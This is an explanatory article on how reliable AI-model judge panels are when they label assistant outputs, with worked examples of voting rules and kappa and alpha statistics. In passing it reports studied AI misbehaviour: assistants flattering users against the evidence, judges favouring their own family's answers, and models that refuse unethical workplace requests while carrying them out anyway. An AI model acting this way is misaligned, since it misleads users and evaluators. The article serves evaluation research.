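# Inter-rater reliability when AI models supply the ground-truth ratings of assistant outputs

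## What it means for AI models to supply the ground truth

Inter-rater reliability is how closely separate raters agree when they rate the same things. Doctors, psychologists and linguists have long measured it for human raters. Since about 2023, AI developers have used AI models for more and more of their rating work, and many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) now take their correct labels from a vote among several models. Developers often cite a measure of the models' agreement to support those labels.

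Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 answers that an AI assistant gave to people who showed it their poems, business plans and political opinions, and wants to know how many flatter the user. Some answers give deserved praise, while others call a business plan brilliant even though it has no way of making money. The developer sends each answer, with the message that prompted it, to three language models from different companies and asks each model whether the answer flatters the user, yes or no. No model has access to the others' replies. If at least two reply yes, the developer records the answer as flattering.

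An *item* is one thing to rate, here a user's message and the assistant's answer. A *rater* is a person or AI model that labels or scores items, and a *judge* is an AI model acting as a rater. Several judges that rate the same items form a *panel* if someone combines their ratings into one label for each item, the *panel label*. The three judges here come from different *model families*, which are groups of models from one developer that share a training lineage. All three follow the same *rubric*, the written instructions and scale for labelling an item. The rubric for these 1,000 answers has to define flattery, perhaps as praise or agreement that the user's work or claim does not merit. An item is *unanimous* when all the judges agree on it and *split* when they do not.

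*Ground truth* is the label that an evaluation treats as correct. In a multiple-choice exam, the question writer sets the correct answer in advance. The 1,000 answers have no preset correct labels, so the developer chooses to treat the panel label as ground truth, though it can be wrong.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) used nearly this arrangement to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. One judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic labelled every response, and a Google model broke ties. The first two judges disagreed in 23.2% of cases when the user's pressure came in the opening message and 19.8% when it came in a follow-up. All three judges were also among the five models under test, so the researchers checked whether judges favoured their own families and found no systematic sign of it.

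### Repeating, agreeing and being right

If the developer now reports "90% agreement", that could mean that one judge rated all 1,000 items twice and gave 900 of them the same label both times, that two judges gave the same label to 900 items, or that a judge's labels matched a person's 90% of the time. Agreement with a person comes closest to showing that the labels capture flattery.

Published papers use much the same words to report a judge's agreement with itself, with another judge and with human annotators, but the percentages are not comparable. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two very similar answers, then swapped their order. The verdict stayed the same 65% of the time. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two judges reached the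 same decision on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of 180 decisions about whether a response broke a given rule.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes first testing whether a judge's scores hold steady when the wording of the prompt changes, which requires no human labels. Only a judge that passes this test is then compared with people.

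*Reliability* is how closely ratings of the same items agree, whether they come from one judge rating repeatedly or from different judges. *Validity* is how well a label captures what it is supposed to measure.

Measurements can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong. For example, if three companies calibrate their kitchen scales against the same faulty test weight, all three scales might read 550 grams every time they weigh a 500-gram bag of flour. Weighing the bag again on any of them would not reveal the error.

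The same can happen with flattery. Suppose all three judges mistake warmth for flattery. They would all label an answer as flattery if it thanked the user for sharing a draft and then explained why its central claim was false. None of them would apply that label to a dry answer that endorsed the false claim. The judges would be unanimous and wrong on both items, and a second run would give the same result. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, met this difficulty with AI tutors, where a warm correction can look very similar to a warm reply that gives in to the student's mistake. They used two judges, reported the judges' disagreements as a warning about reliability, and brought in people to adjudicate.

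Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges that give steady verdicts also give valid ones. Seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style of a claim, which should not have affected the verdict. Others changed the substance, for instance by stretching a finding about one river basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. At settings that kept the judges steady under stylistic edits, their verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of those edits but changed on only 31.9% of the substantive ones. These figures are for scientific overclaiming, and results for flattery might be better or worse. Under any rubric, though, judges can be reliable without being valid, since three judges that answered no to all 1,000 items would be perfectly consistent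 and never disagree, even if many of their answers were wrong.

Reliability still matters because ratings can't be valid without it. If there is a right answer about whether a given item is flattery, then when judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Low agreement is therefore evidence of a problem with the ratings, although high agreement doesn't establish that they are valid.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-stage model from social science that helps show where a measurement goes wrong. The stages are the broad concept (everything people mean by flattery), one definition of it, an instrument (here the judges with their rubric), and the scores. If a rubric leaves out false agreement, the fault is in the definition, and better judges will not fix it.

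Even agreement with people can mislead, because an AI judge could match a fair share of human votes for reasons unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two competing answers, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes in one well-known benchmark, where guessing would match about half.

### Two uses of panel labels

In direct scoring, the developer counts the 1,000 panel labels and publishes the share of yes labels as the assistant's flattery rate. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for models that anyone can download and modify, takes every headline result from the majority vote of three judges across fifteen benchmarks. All three judges agreed on only about 22% of the roughly 280,000 responses that had a full set of votes, and the headline scores don't show this disagreement.

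The developer can also use the labels as an answer key. Suppose it has a small, cheap model that could screen every answer for flattery before it reaches the user. To test this detector, the developer runs it on the 1,000 items and counts how often it matches the panel label. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* to find out which cheaper judges could supply the rewards for training another model. They compared each candidate separately with each of three leading models, which they call "golden verifiers", and then averaged the results. They used a majority vote of the three only to check how well the golden verifiers agreed. They state that agreement with a golden verifier does not establish correctness.

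A single model can also supply the answer key. For the code-quality benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), senior engineers scored 15 directories of code. The researchers tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to label everything else. They decline to call the result expert human labels because the model produced most of them.

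The effect of a wrong label depends on how the panel's labels are used. Suppose the panel marks an honest, friendly answer as flattery. If the labels score the assistant directly, the mistake adds one to the assistant's flattery count. If they serve as the answer key for a flattery detector, the test marks a detector wrong for labeling that answer correctly and marks it right for repeating the panel's mistake, so the test partly measures how closely the detector resembles the panel.

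### Why developers turn to panels

Most of the reasons for using AI models as raters are practical. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard for preferences but also "exceptionally slow and costly". *Safety Direction Adapter* needed verdicts on hundreds of thousands of responses. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, rules out manual labelling at its scale. It uses one judge to rate every response and an expert to label 320 of them as a check. Medical and legal rubrics need experts, who are even scarcer than ordinary annotators.

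Plesner and colleagues paid about $133 per 1,000 medical tasks for their most expensive golden verifier, which made nearly twelve checks on each task at a little over one cent per check. The cheap judge they favoured cost 45 cents for the same 1,000 tasks.

Berlin and Swanda (2026) work at Cisco, where AI-made labels help to train and test systems that detect harmful content. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, they argue that no human annotator can keep all of their definitions in mind, since the one for harassment alone runs to over 300 lines. They also argue that retraining people after every revision would cost too much, whereas a model can read the current text with each item. When three models and three people applied the same definitions to 392 conversations, the models were unanimous more often in all three categories.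 For non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 30.1% of conversations and the models on 8.4%. The gap was small for harassment, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models.

Besides these reliability figures, Berlin and Swanda also claim better accuracy, because the models' labels came closer to an expert's rulings under the long definitions than under short ones. When models from different companies disagree, they recommend rewriting the definition rather than taking a majority vote, because they think the disagreement exposes a gap in the definition that a vote would only hide.

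### From human annotators to panels

Before AI judges were available, researchers graded open-ended text by paying people to rate it or by using a program to measure its word overlap with a reference text. Word overlap is a poor measure of a chat assistant's answers, because two good answers to the same request may share few words.

Zheng and colleagues gave the use of AI models as raters its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its first systematic test. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions. Six models answered them, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, voted on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did a lot to make AI judges respectable, but it measured agreement about preference, and they acknowledge that they largely neglected safety. Preference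 is also an awkward standard for flattery, since people may well prefer the answer that flatters them.

A single judge brings its own bias to every item. Zheng and colleagues suspected that some judges favoured their own answers, but had too little data to confirm it. Researchers soon tried using several judges together. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an early example, ChatEval (2023), in which several models with assigned personas debate the quality of a text before their verdicts are counted.

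*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the panel in its present form, without debate. Three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI scored each answer independently, and the researchers pooled the scores. On three question-answering datasets, the panel matched human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price. Anthropic's small model alone did slightly better than the panel on one of the three. GPT-4's weak results were partly due to its instructions. On one dataset, telling it not to overthink brought it level with the OpenAI model on the panel, though still behind the panel as a whole. Every judge in these tests also had a correct reference answer to compare with, which a judge of flattery does not have. Verga and colleagues described the judges' task as close to "fuzzy string matching".

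By 2026 AI judging is routine, and Chehbouni and colleagues list a "jury" among the ordinary ways to set it up. In the workflow they describe, a team chooses its criteria, adjusts models and prompts, scores all the items, and reports how well the scores correlate with some reference. The amount of human work behind that reference varies widely. *SciIntBench* had three people label almost 1,000 responses, while *PersistBench* (2026) checked its sycophancy judge on 50, and the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matched the human label on 78% of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, both found that judges' mistakes overlap heavily, which weakens the usual argument that judges from different companies will make different mistakes.

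*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common shortcut. Experts rate whatever sample is convenient, and the developer compares their ratings with the AI ratings. If agreement exceeds a chosen threshold, the developer relies on the AI ratings alone from then on.

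## How a panel of models produces a label

Before the three judges see any of the 1,000 answers, the developer has to decide what counts as flattery, how the judges may reply, how to send them the answers and how to combine their votes. The same models can give very different labels when these decisions change.

### Defining the property and writing the rubric

The developer starts by defining flattery. Otherwise, two judges may disagree about an answer because they define flattery differently. For example, if the assistant calls a user's short story "wonderful", that might count as flattery because the story is poor, because the assistant praises every story, or because the user asked for criticism. A good rubric specifies which of these reasons count and includes examples of close cases.

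Trying the rubric on a small sample exposes gaps before they affect every label. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, did this with a set of categories for labelling what AI agents do as they work. Two of the researchers used 30 sentences to find and clarify ambiguous definitions. They then stopped changing the wording and separately labelled the same 20 new sentences. Their kappa, a measure of agreement above chance that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87 on the ten broadest categories and 0.72 on the 46 narrower ones. The test was small, but the new sentences let the researchers check the definitions on cases they hadn't used to revise them. They also built a library of ambiguous quotations, each with the label people chose and the rule behind it. Models can use this library when labelling similar cases.

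### The scale, and whether a judge may abstain

Yes/no answers are easy to count, but they put a slightly generous compliment in the same category as shameless praise. A seven-point scale can record the difference only if the judges use the whole scale. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Two of them gave at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion to just two neighbouring scores, although the rubric described the points on the scale.

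In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a response favoured some value. They had one model write seven possible ways of answering, from extreme opposition to extreme support, and then match each real response to the nearest of the seven. They didn't ask for a number directly because the results were often inconsistent.

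The developer also has to decide whether a judge may answer "cannot tell". For example, the assistant may have praised an attached essay that the dataset doesn't include. A judge that must answer yes or no will guess, and the finished dataset won't show which verdicts were guesses. If all three judges tend to guess the same way, the item will look like a clear case.

Judges given a "cannot tell" option don't always use it when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that could label a factual claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. The benchmark labelled 150 claims "conflicting", but a panel of three judges chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7% of them, and four judges tested individually did so for between 21.3% and 48.0%. The instructions had described conflicting evidence in detail and given three examples of the label.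 When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had mislabelled. These rates depend on the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, whose reliability nobody has measured separately. Even so, a developer who allows "cannot tell" should include some items in the pilot for which it is the right reply.

### Choosing the judges and hiding the author

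A panel of models from several companies works less well if one of the judges comes from the company that made the assistant. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. Comparing rankings of the same answer keeps a model from appearing biased merely because it writes good answers. The researchers had not finished their review by physicians, so the result shows that the judges differed but not whose ranking was right.

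Hiding the names did little to prevent this preference, which shrank by less than a tenth of a position when the researchers revealed them. Most of it must therefore come from the text itself, perhaps from a style or a kind of reasoning that the judge shares with the model that wrote it. It is safer to leave out judges from the company whose model is under test, as *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, does. That can reduce a panel of three to two, so a developer might keep a judge from a fourth company in reserve.

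Hiding the author is still worthwhile, because names and labels cause an error of their own. Chae and colleagues took sets of story ideas that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The first description raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. With no description, the judges showed no general preference for their own sets after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. This need not conflict with the medical study because, unlike the medical answers, the story ideas came from a fixed list of sentences and carried no trace of any model's writing style.

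Information about the author can also reach the judges by accident. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that changing only a document's filename shifted judges' scores, and recommends scrambling all such metadata before judging.

### Sending the items

If a judge rates many answers in one conversation, its earlier verdicts can influence the later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models yes/no questions either alone or after a run of mostly yes or mostly no verdicts. The history shifted later verdicts by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain. Starting a new conversation for every item removes this influence.

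Rating one output per prompt costs more than batching, because the developer has to send the full rubric every time. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, found that putting up to 100 tweets in one prompt cut costs by over 80%, while six of eight models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points with batches of 250 or more, and many of their replies became unreadable. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), batching lowered one model's agreement with the reference labels in some reviews, while another model was more stable.

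These findings are compatible with Temkit's, because overall accuracy can hold steady while individual verdicts change in both directions. A list of tweets in one prompt also differs from a conversation in which the judge can see its past replies, and tweets are much shorter than most assistant answers. A developer who wants to save money by batching could first label a few hundred items with and without batching and count the labels that change.

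When judges compare two answers instead of rating one, they may favour whichever comes first. The usual precaution is to send each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times. Ansari and colleagues shuffled their lists of eight answers separately for every judge and question, so that no answer always benefited from the same position.

A judge may also give different replies to the same prompt. Chae and colleagues ran each rating three times and Temkit ran each condition ten times, which averages out random variation but does not correct consistent misreadings. Temkit also notes that a company can update a model without notice and without changing its name, so the developer should record the exact version wherever the company provides one.

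### Replies that software cannot read

A program normally reads the judges' replies and records the verdicts, but it can fail to read a reply even when the judge has returned a verdict. In a test described in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a program rejected 211 of 612 replies because the judge had wrapped its structured output in code formatting marks. Two versions of the judging criteria were used 306 times each, and 188 of the rejected replies came from one version and 23 from the other. A developer who compared the versions using only the readable replies would have been comparing results on very different sets of items.

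Judges may also refuse to rate an item. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none. Judges are more likely to refuse sensitive items, so dropping every refused item can leave a dataset with too few sensitive ones. Recording refusals as formatting errors would also lead the developer to fix the formatting instead of addressing the refusals.

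The developer should decide before the run whether to retry failed replies, and then publish how many failures remain. The developer can also report the result as a range, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does for how often rewording a policy flips a judge's verdict. Its lower figure excludes unreadable replies, and its upper figure counts each one as a flip.

The range is wider in some studies than in others. Temkit could not read 7.09% of replies, and the least favourable assumption about them cut the main effect from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 judgments were unreadable. But for five of the seven judges, the error rate changed by less than two percentage points depending on whether these judgments were counted as positive, counted as negative or excluded.

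### Combining the votes

Suppose each of the three judges votes yes on 140 of the 1,000 answers. All three vote yes on the same 70 answers, exactly two on another 60, and exactly one on another 90. All three vote no on the remaining 780. The flattery rate depends on the rule that turns these votes into labels.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Answers labelled as flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Three | 70 (7%) |
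| Majority | At least two | 130 (13%) |
| Any judge | At least one | 220 (22%) |

Unanimity prevents false positives when only one or two judges are mistaken, but it misses any flattery that even one judge overlooks. It suits a dataset in which every positive example needs to be clear. The any-judge rule catches more flattery but produces more false positives, so it suits a first search for problems that people will then examine. Majority voting falls between them. None of these rules corrects an error that all three judges make.

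In this example, any two judges agree on 900 answers, so the third judge decides the majority label for the other 100. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measured how often each judge decides the label in its own panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by leaving out each judge in turn. Without Gemini, the other two judges disagreed on 11.1% of verdicts, and the remaining pair disagreed more often when either of the other judges was left out.

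If judges tend to accept too much or reject too much, a voting rule that favors the opposite verdict can do better than a majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 14 models to judge feedback on students' computer programs and compared the results with human labels. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. When the researchers counted feedback as invalid if at least four judges rejected it, they caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. This rule also gave a better estimate of how much of each model's feedback was valid, with a largest error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. They needed human labels to find that four was the best number, and a different task might need another.

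The veto rule's estimates were close, even though it still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In 1,000 items with that share, the panel would wrongly accept about 52 of the 75 invalid items and wrongly reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. About 94 labels would be wrong, but the panel's estimate of the valid share would be off by only one percentage point.

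The combining rule also determines how much a missing vote matters. Suppose one judge gives no readable reply for 40 of the 1,000 answers, and the other two both say no to 33 of these, both say yes to three and split on four. Under majority voting, the missing vote could change the label on only the four split answers. It could change 33 labels under the any-judge rule and three under unanimity. Software can make the problem worse by counting a missing vote as a vote for one side. In the study of student feedback, an item counted as valid only if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid, so every missing reply acted as a vote against the item. At first, 9.7% of the judgments were missing and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The error fell to 4.8 points only after the researchers recovered most of the missing judgments.

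The developer can combine numerical scores by taking the median (the middle score) or the mean. If the judges rate an answer 2, 3 and 7 for flattery, the median is 3 and the mean is 4. *RoPoLL* (2026) criticises earlier panels for using the mean without considering what happens when one judge is badly wrong. An extreme score pulls the mean towards it. With three judges, the median stays the same however extreme the outlying score is, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that two judges share.

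If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the median is the same as a majority vote, and the mean is the share of judges who said yes. The mean would put the flattery rate in the invented dataset at 14%, and it preserves some information about disagreement that the other rules discard. *DLawBench* uses the median because votes of 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.67, a score that no judge gave. It compares the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two criteria that required the most professional judgment, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

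More elaborate methods give some judges more weight than others. The best known, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. But Kohli found that no weighting scheme could compensate for mistakes the judges share.

### Three judges and OpenAI's model spec

The choice of rule had a large effect in Zhang and colleagues' study. They tested whether five OpenAI models followed the company's model spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asked for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs.

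Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges. Each received the entire spec, one request and one model's response. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The researchers combined the last two into a single label, "problematic", and normally took a majority vote. A response could therefore be labelled "problematic" because the spec was unclear, even if the model had broken no rule. o3 was also one of the five models under test, so it rated some of its own responses.

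Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42, which the researchers call moderate.

The average agreement of about 72% between pairs of judges means that all three judges agreed on about 58% of responses, because when three judges choose between two labels, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. For the remaining 42%, the label depended on the rule for combining the judges' votes.

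The researchers were most interested in requests for which all five models failed, since that might point to a fault in the spec itself. By majority vote of the judges, all five failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, meaning requests that the models had answered in very different ways, compared with 0.7% of scenarios in which their answers were similar. When an objection from any one judge was enough to count as a failure, the figure for high-disagreement scenarios rose to 49.4%.

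The responses and the judges' verdicts were the same under both rules. The gap is so wide because a scenario counts only if all five responses are labeled "problematic". If exactly one judge objects to each response, and not always the same judge, majority voting labels none of the five responses problematic, while the any-judge rule labels all of them problematic.

It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. The researchers examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the spec and few from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. A vote can produce a label for this response,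 but it can't settle whether the spec's demand for accuracy covers omissions. Such disagreements were useful to a study looking for unclear passages in the spec, but measuring how often OpenAI's models break the rules would require human rulings on what the rules mean.

### One set of comments, three procedures

*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) used the same three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but changed the procedure. The models labelled YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal to work abroad. The labels covered the writer's stance on migration, main reason, values and emotion, which together made up a "persona". Three native speakers independently labelled 300 of the comments and could mark a comment as expressing no persona. In the final human labels, 116 comments (39%) were marked this way.

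In the first procedure, the researchers pasted 20 to 50 comments at a time into each model's chat window and told it to give every comment all four labels. In the second, they sent the same instructions with one comment at a time. The third was the same as the second, except that the models could reply that a comment expressed no persona.

| Procedure | Kappa among the three models | Majority label's score against human labels |
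|---|---|---|
| Batches, forced choice | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| One at a time, forced choice | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One at a time, could abstain | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The last column gives macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Each category gets a score that combines the share of its assigned labels that were right with the share of its true members that the models found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

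Kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.72 when comments were sent singly instead of in batches, but the second procedure also replaced the chat windows with a direct software connection and changed the output format and the models' default settings. Nyachhyon and colleagues therefore don't credit the whole improvement to sending comments singly. They conclude only that the low figure came from how they had collected the labels, not from a limit on what the models could do.

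In the second procedure, the models assigned a persona to all 116 comments that had none according to the human labels. A developer who looked only at agreement would have missed this and stopped there, since 0.72 was well above the native speakers' kappa of 0.55. On comments to which two native speakers had both given a persona, the individual models scored between 0.83 and 0.86. Their overall score was low because they found opinions in comments that didn't express any.

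Only the option to abstain changed between the second and third procedures, so this comparison is cleaner. Agreement fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.65, while the score against the human labels rose from 0.50 to 0.74. On comments where two native speakers agreed, the individual models now scored between 0.75 and 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the third native speaker.

Abstaining introduced some new mistakes. Of the comments that did express a persona, Gemini abstained on 4.9%, Claude on 8.2% and GPT on 15.8%. Some old mistakes also remained. When one commenter asked, "How much can one genuinely save over there?", all three models still recorded the question as support for migration, although the human label was "no persona". The models' instructions also included two examples of comments without a persona that the human guidelines lacked, which may have helped the models.

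The researchers had already used labels from the first procedure to train smaller models to do the same labeling. The best of these models scored 0.34 against the human labels, slightly below the 0.39 scored by the labels it was trained on.

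## How agreement beyond chance is computed

After tightening the rubric, the developer runs the three judges again on the same 1,000 answers. Each judge now finds flattery in 100 answers instead of 140. The verdicts of two of them, A and B, look like this:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A says no | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

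The judges agree on 920 of the 1,000 answers, so raw agreement is 0.92. But two judges that rarely label answers yes will agree on most of them, whatever the answers contain. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its 100 yes labels at random. B would then label yes about a tenth of A's 100 yes answers, which is 10, and label no about nine tenths of A's 900 no answers, which is 810. The judges would agree on about 820 answers, so chance agreement is 0.82.

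*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the two figures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Counting disagreements gives the same result. Random labelling would produce 180 disagreements, and the judges had 80, which is 100 fewer, a reduction of 56%.

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than random labelling would, and negative when they agree less often than that. Kappa is undefined if both judges say no to everything, because observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Random labelling is only a baseline, and it depends on how often each judge says yes, so kappas from datasets with different base rates (shares of answers that count as flattery) are hard to compare.

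### Different models of chance

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares three coefficients for two raters. They use the formula above with the same observed agreement and differ only in the chance term.

The coefficient S treats every label as equally likely. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so S is 0.84 for judges A and B. Its weakness is that a developer can raise it by adding labels that nobody uses. If the rubric had also offered "cannot tell" and neither judge had chosen it, chance agreement would drop to a third and S would rise to 0.88.

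*Scott's pi* estimates chance agreement by pooling both judges' labels and assuming that random labelling would follow the pooled distribution. A and B together gave 200 yes labels out of 2,000, so chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and pi is 0.56. Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own distribution instead. The two coefficients are equal here because A and B said yes equally often.

Now suppose that A says yes to 130 answers and B to only 70. They still both say yes to 60 answers and no to 860, but A alone says yes to 70 and B alone to 10. Pi is still 0.556, because the pooled share of yes labels hasn't changed. Kappa rises slightly, to 0.560. Judges who say yes at different rates would agree less often by chance, so the same 92% agreement exceeds chance by a little more.

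For the same observed agreement, Cohen's kappa is higher when the raters differ more in how often they use each label. Artstein and Poesio defend this with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". These analysts agree less often than two like-minded ones would, but their advice deserves more trust when they do agree. For measuring reliability, though, Artstein and Poesio recommend pi and its relatives. Someone who repeats the labelling may use other raters, and a consistent difference in strictness then makes the labels harder to reproduce, just as random errors do.

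Their advice assumes the raters are interchangeable. Cohen's version is easier to justify for a benchmark that always uses the same three judges, at least until a company withdraws one of the models and the developer has to replace it. The choice rarely matters much in practice because the two values are usually close, and the gap shrinks as the number of raters grows.

### Three judges at once

The third judge, C, also says yes to 100 answers. The votes of all three are as follows:

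| Votes | Answers | Pairs of judges that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 50 | 3 of 3 |
| Two yes, one no | 30 | 1 of 3 |
| One yes, two no | 90 | 1 of 3 |
| Three no | 830 | 3 of 3 |

*Fleiss' kappa* handles any number of raters by counting pairs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the agreement on each answer, which is the share of pairs that agree. It is 1 for the 880 unanimous answers and 1/3 for the 120 split ones.
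2. Average over all the answers: (880 × 1 + 120 × 1/3) / 1,000 = 0.92.
3. Pool the 3,000 verdicts. The yes labels number 3 × 50 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 90 = 300, a share of 0.1, so chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.
4. Apply the usual formula: (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

The result equals the kappa for A and B because every pair of judges in this example has the same two-way table.

The chance term in step 3 is Scott's, extended to more than two raters, but Joseph Fleiss called the coefficient kappa when he published it in 1971, and researchers have confused the names ever since. With two raters, Fleiss' kappa is equivalent to Scott's pi, but *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which studies how people informally test language models, describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. Papers should give the formula or name the software function, because "kappa" alone doesn't identify the coefficient.

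Readers can often check a published Fleiss' kappa. In Zhang and colleagues' study of OpenAI's model spec, the judges labelled 40% of responses as problematic on average, so chance agreement was 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Pairs of judges agreed on 72.2% of responses on average, and (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) gives the published value of 0.42.

A paper may report how often all the judges agreed instead of how often pairs agreed, which gives a lower figure. The three judges of flattery are unanimous on 88% of answers, while an average pair agrees on 92%. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. It tests whether models with software tools will carry out unethical workplace requests. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted 607 responses into four categories, such as complying and refusing while doing the harmful thing anyway. All three chose the same category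 for 91.1% of responses, and an average pair did so for 94.0%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.78, which implies chance agreement of about 0.73. With four categories, chance agreement can be that high only if most labels fall into one of them.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds the condition that raters should be randomly selected from a larger population. Few AI panels meet it, since developers choose the judges by hand, often because they are the best-known models. Fleiss' kappa still measures how well those judges agreed, but it is weak evidence that other models would agree equally well.

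### Missing ratings and Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every answer. If one judge refuses an item or returns something unreadable, the developer has to drop that item from the calculation. *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, avoids this. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

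With complete yes/no data, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa and differs only in the chance term. Fleiss' chance term in effect includes pairs of a rating with itself, while alpha's includes only pairs of separate ratings. The difference is in the fourth decimal place with 3,000 ratings, but it can be visible in a pilot with 20 items.

Alpha can use any item with at least two ratings. Suppose judge C returns no readable reply for 40 answers on which A and B disagree and C would have voted no. The developer drops these answers to compute Fleiss' kappa, which rises from 0.56 to 0.66. The panel seems more reliable because one judge failed on difficult items. Alpha still uses the verdicts of A and B on the 40 answers and stays at 0.56.

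Alpha can't reflect a disagreement when the dissenting rating is missing. If C had instead failed to rate the 30 answers that only it would have marked yes, the two remaining verdicts on each would agree, and alpha would rise to 0.63. Developers should therefore check which items have missing ratings, whichever coefficient they use.

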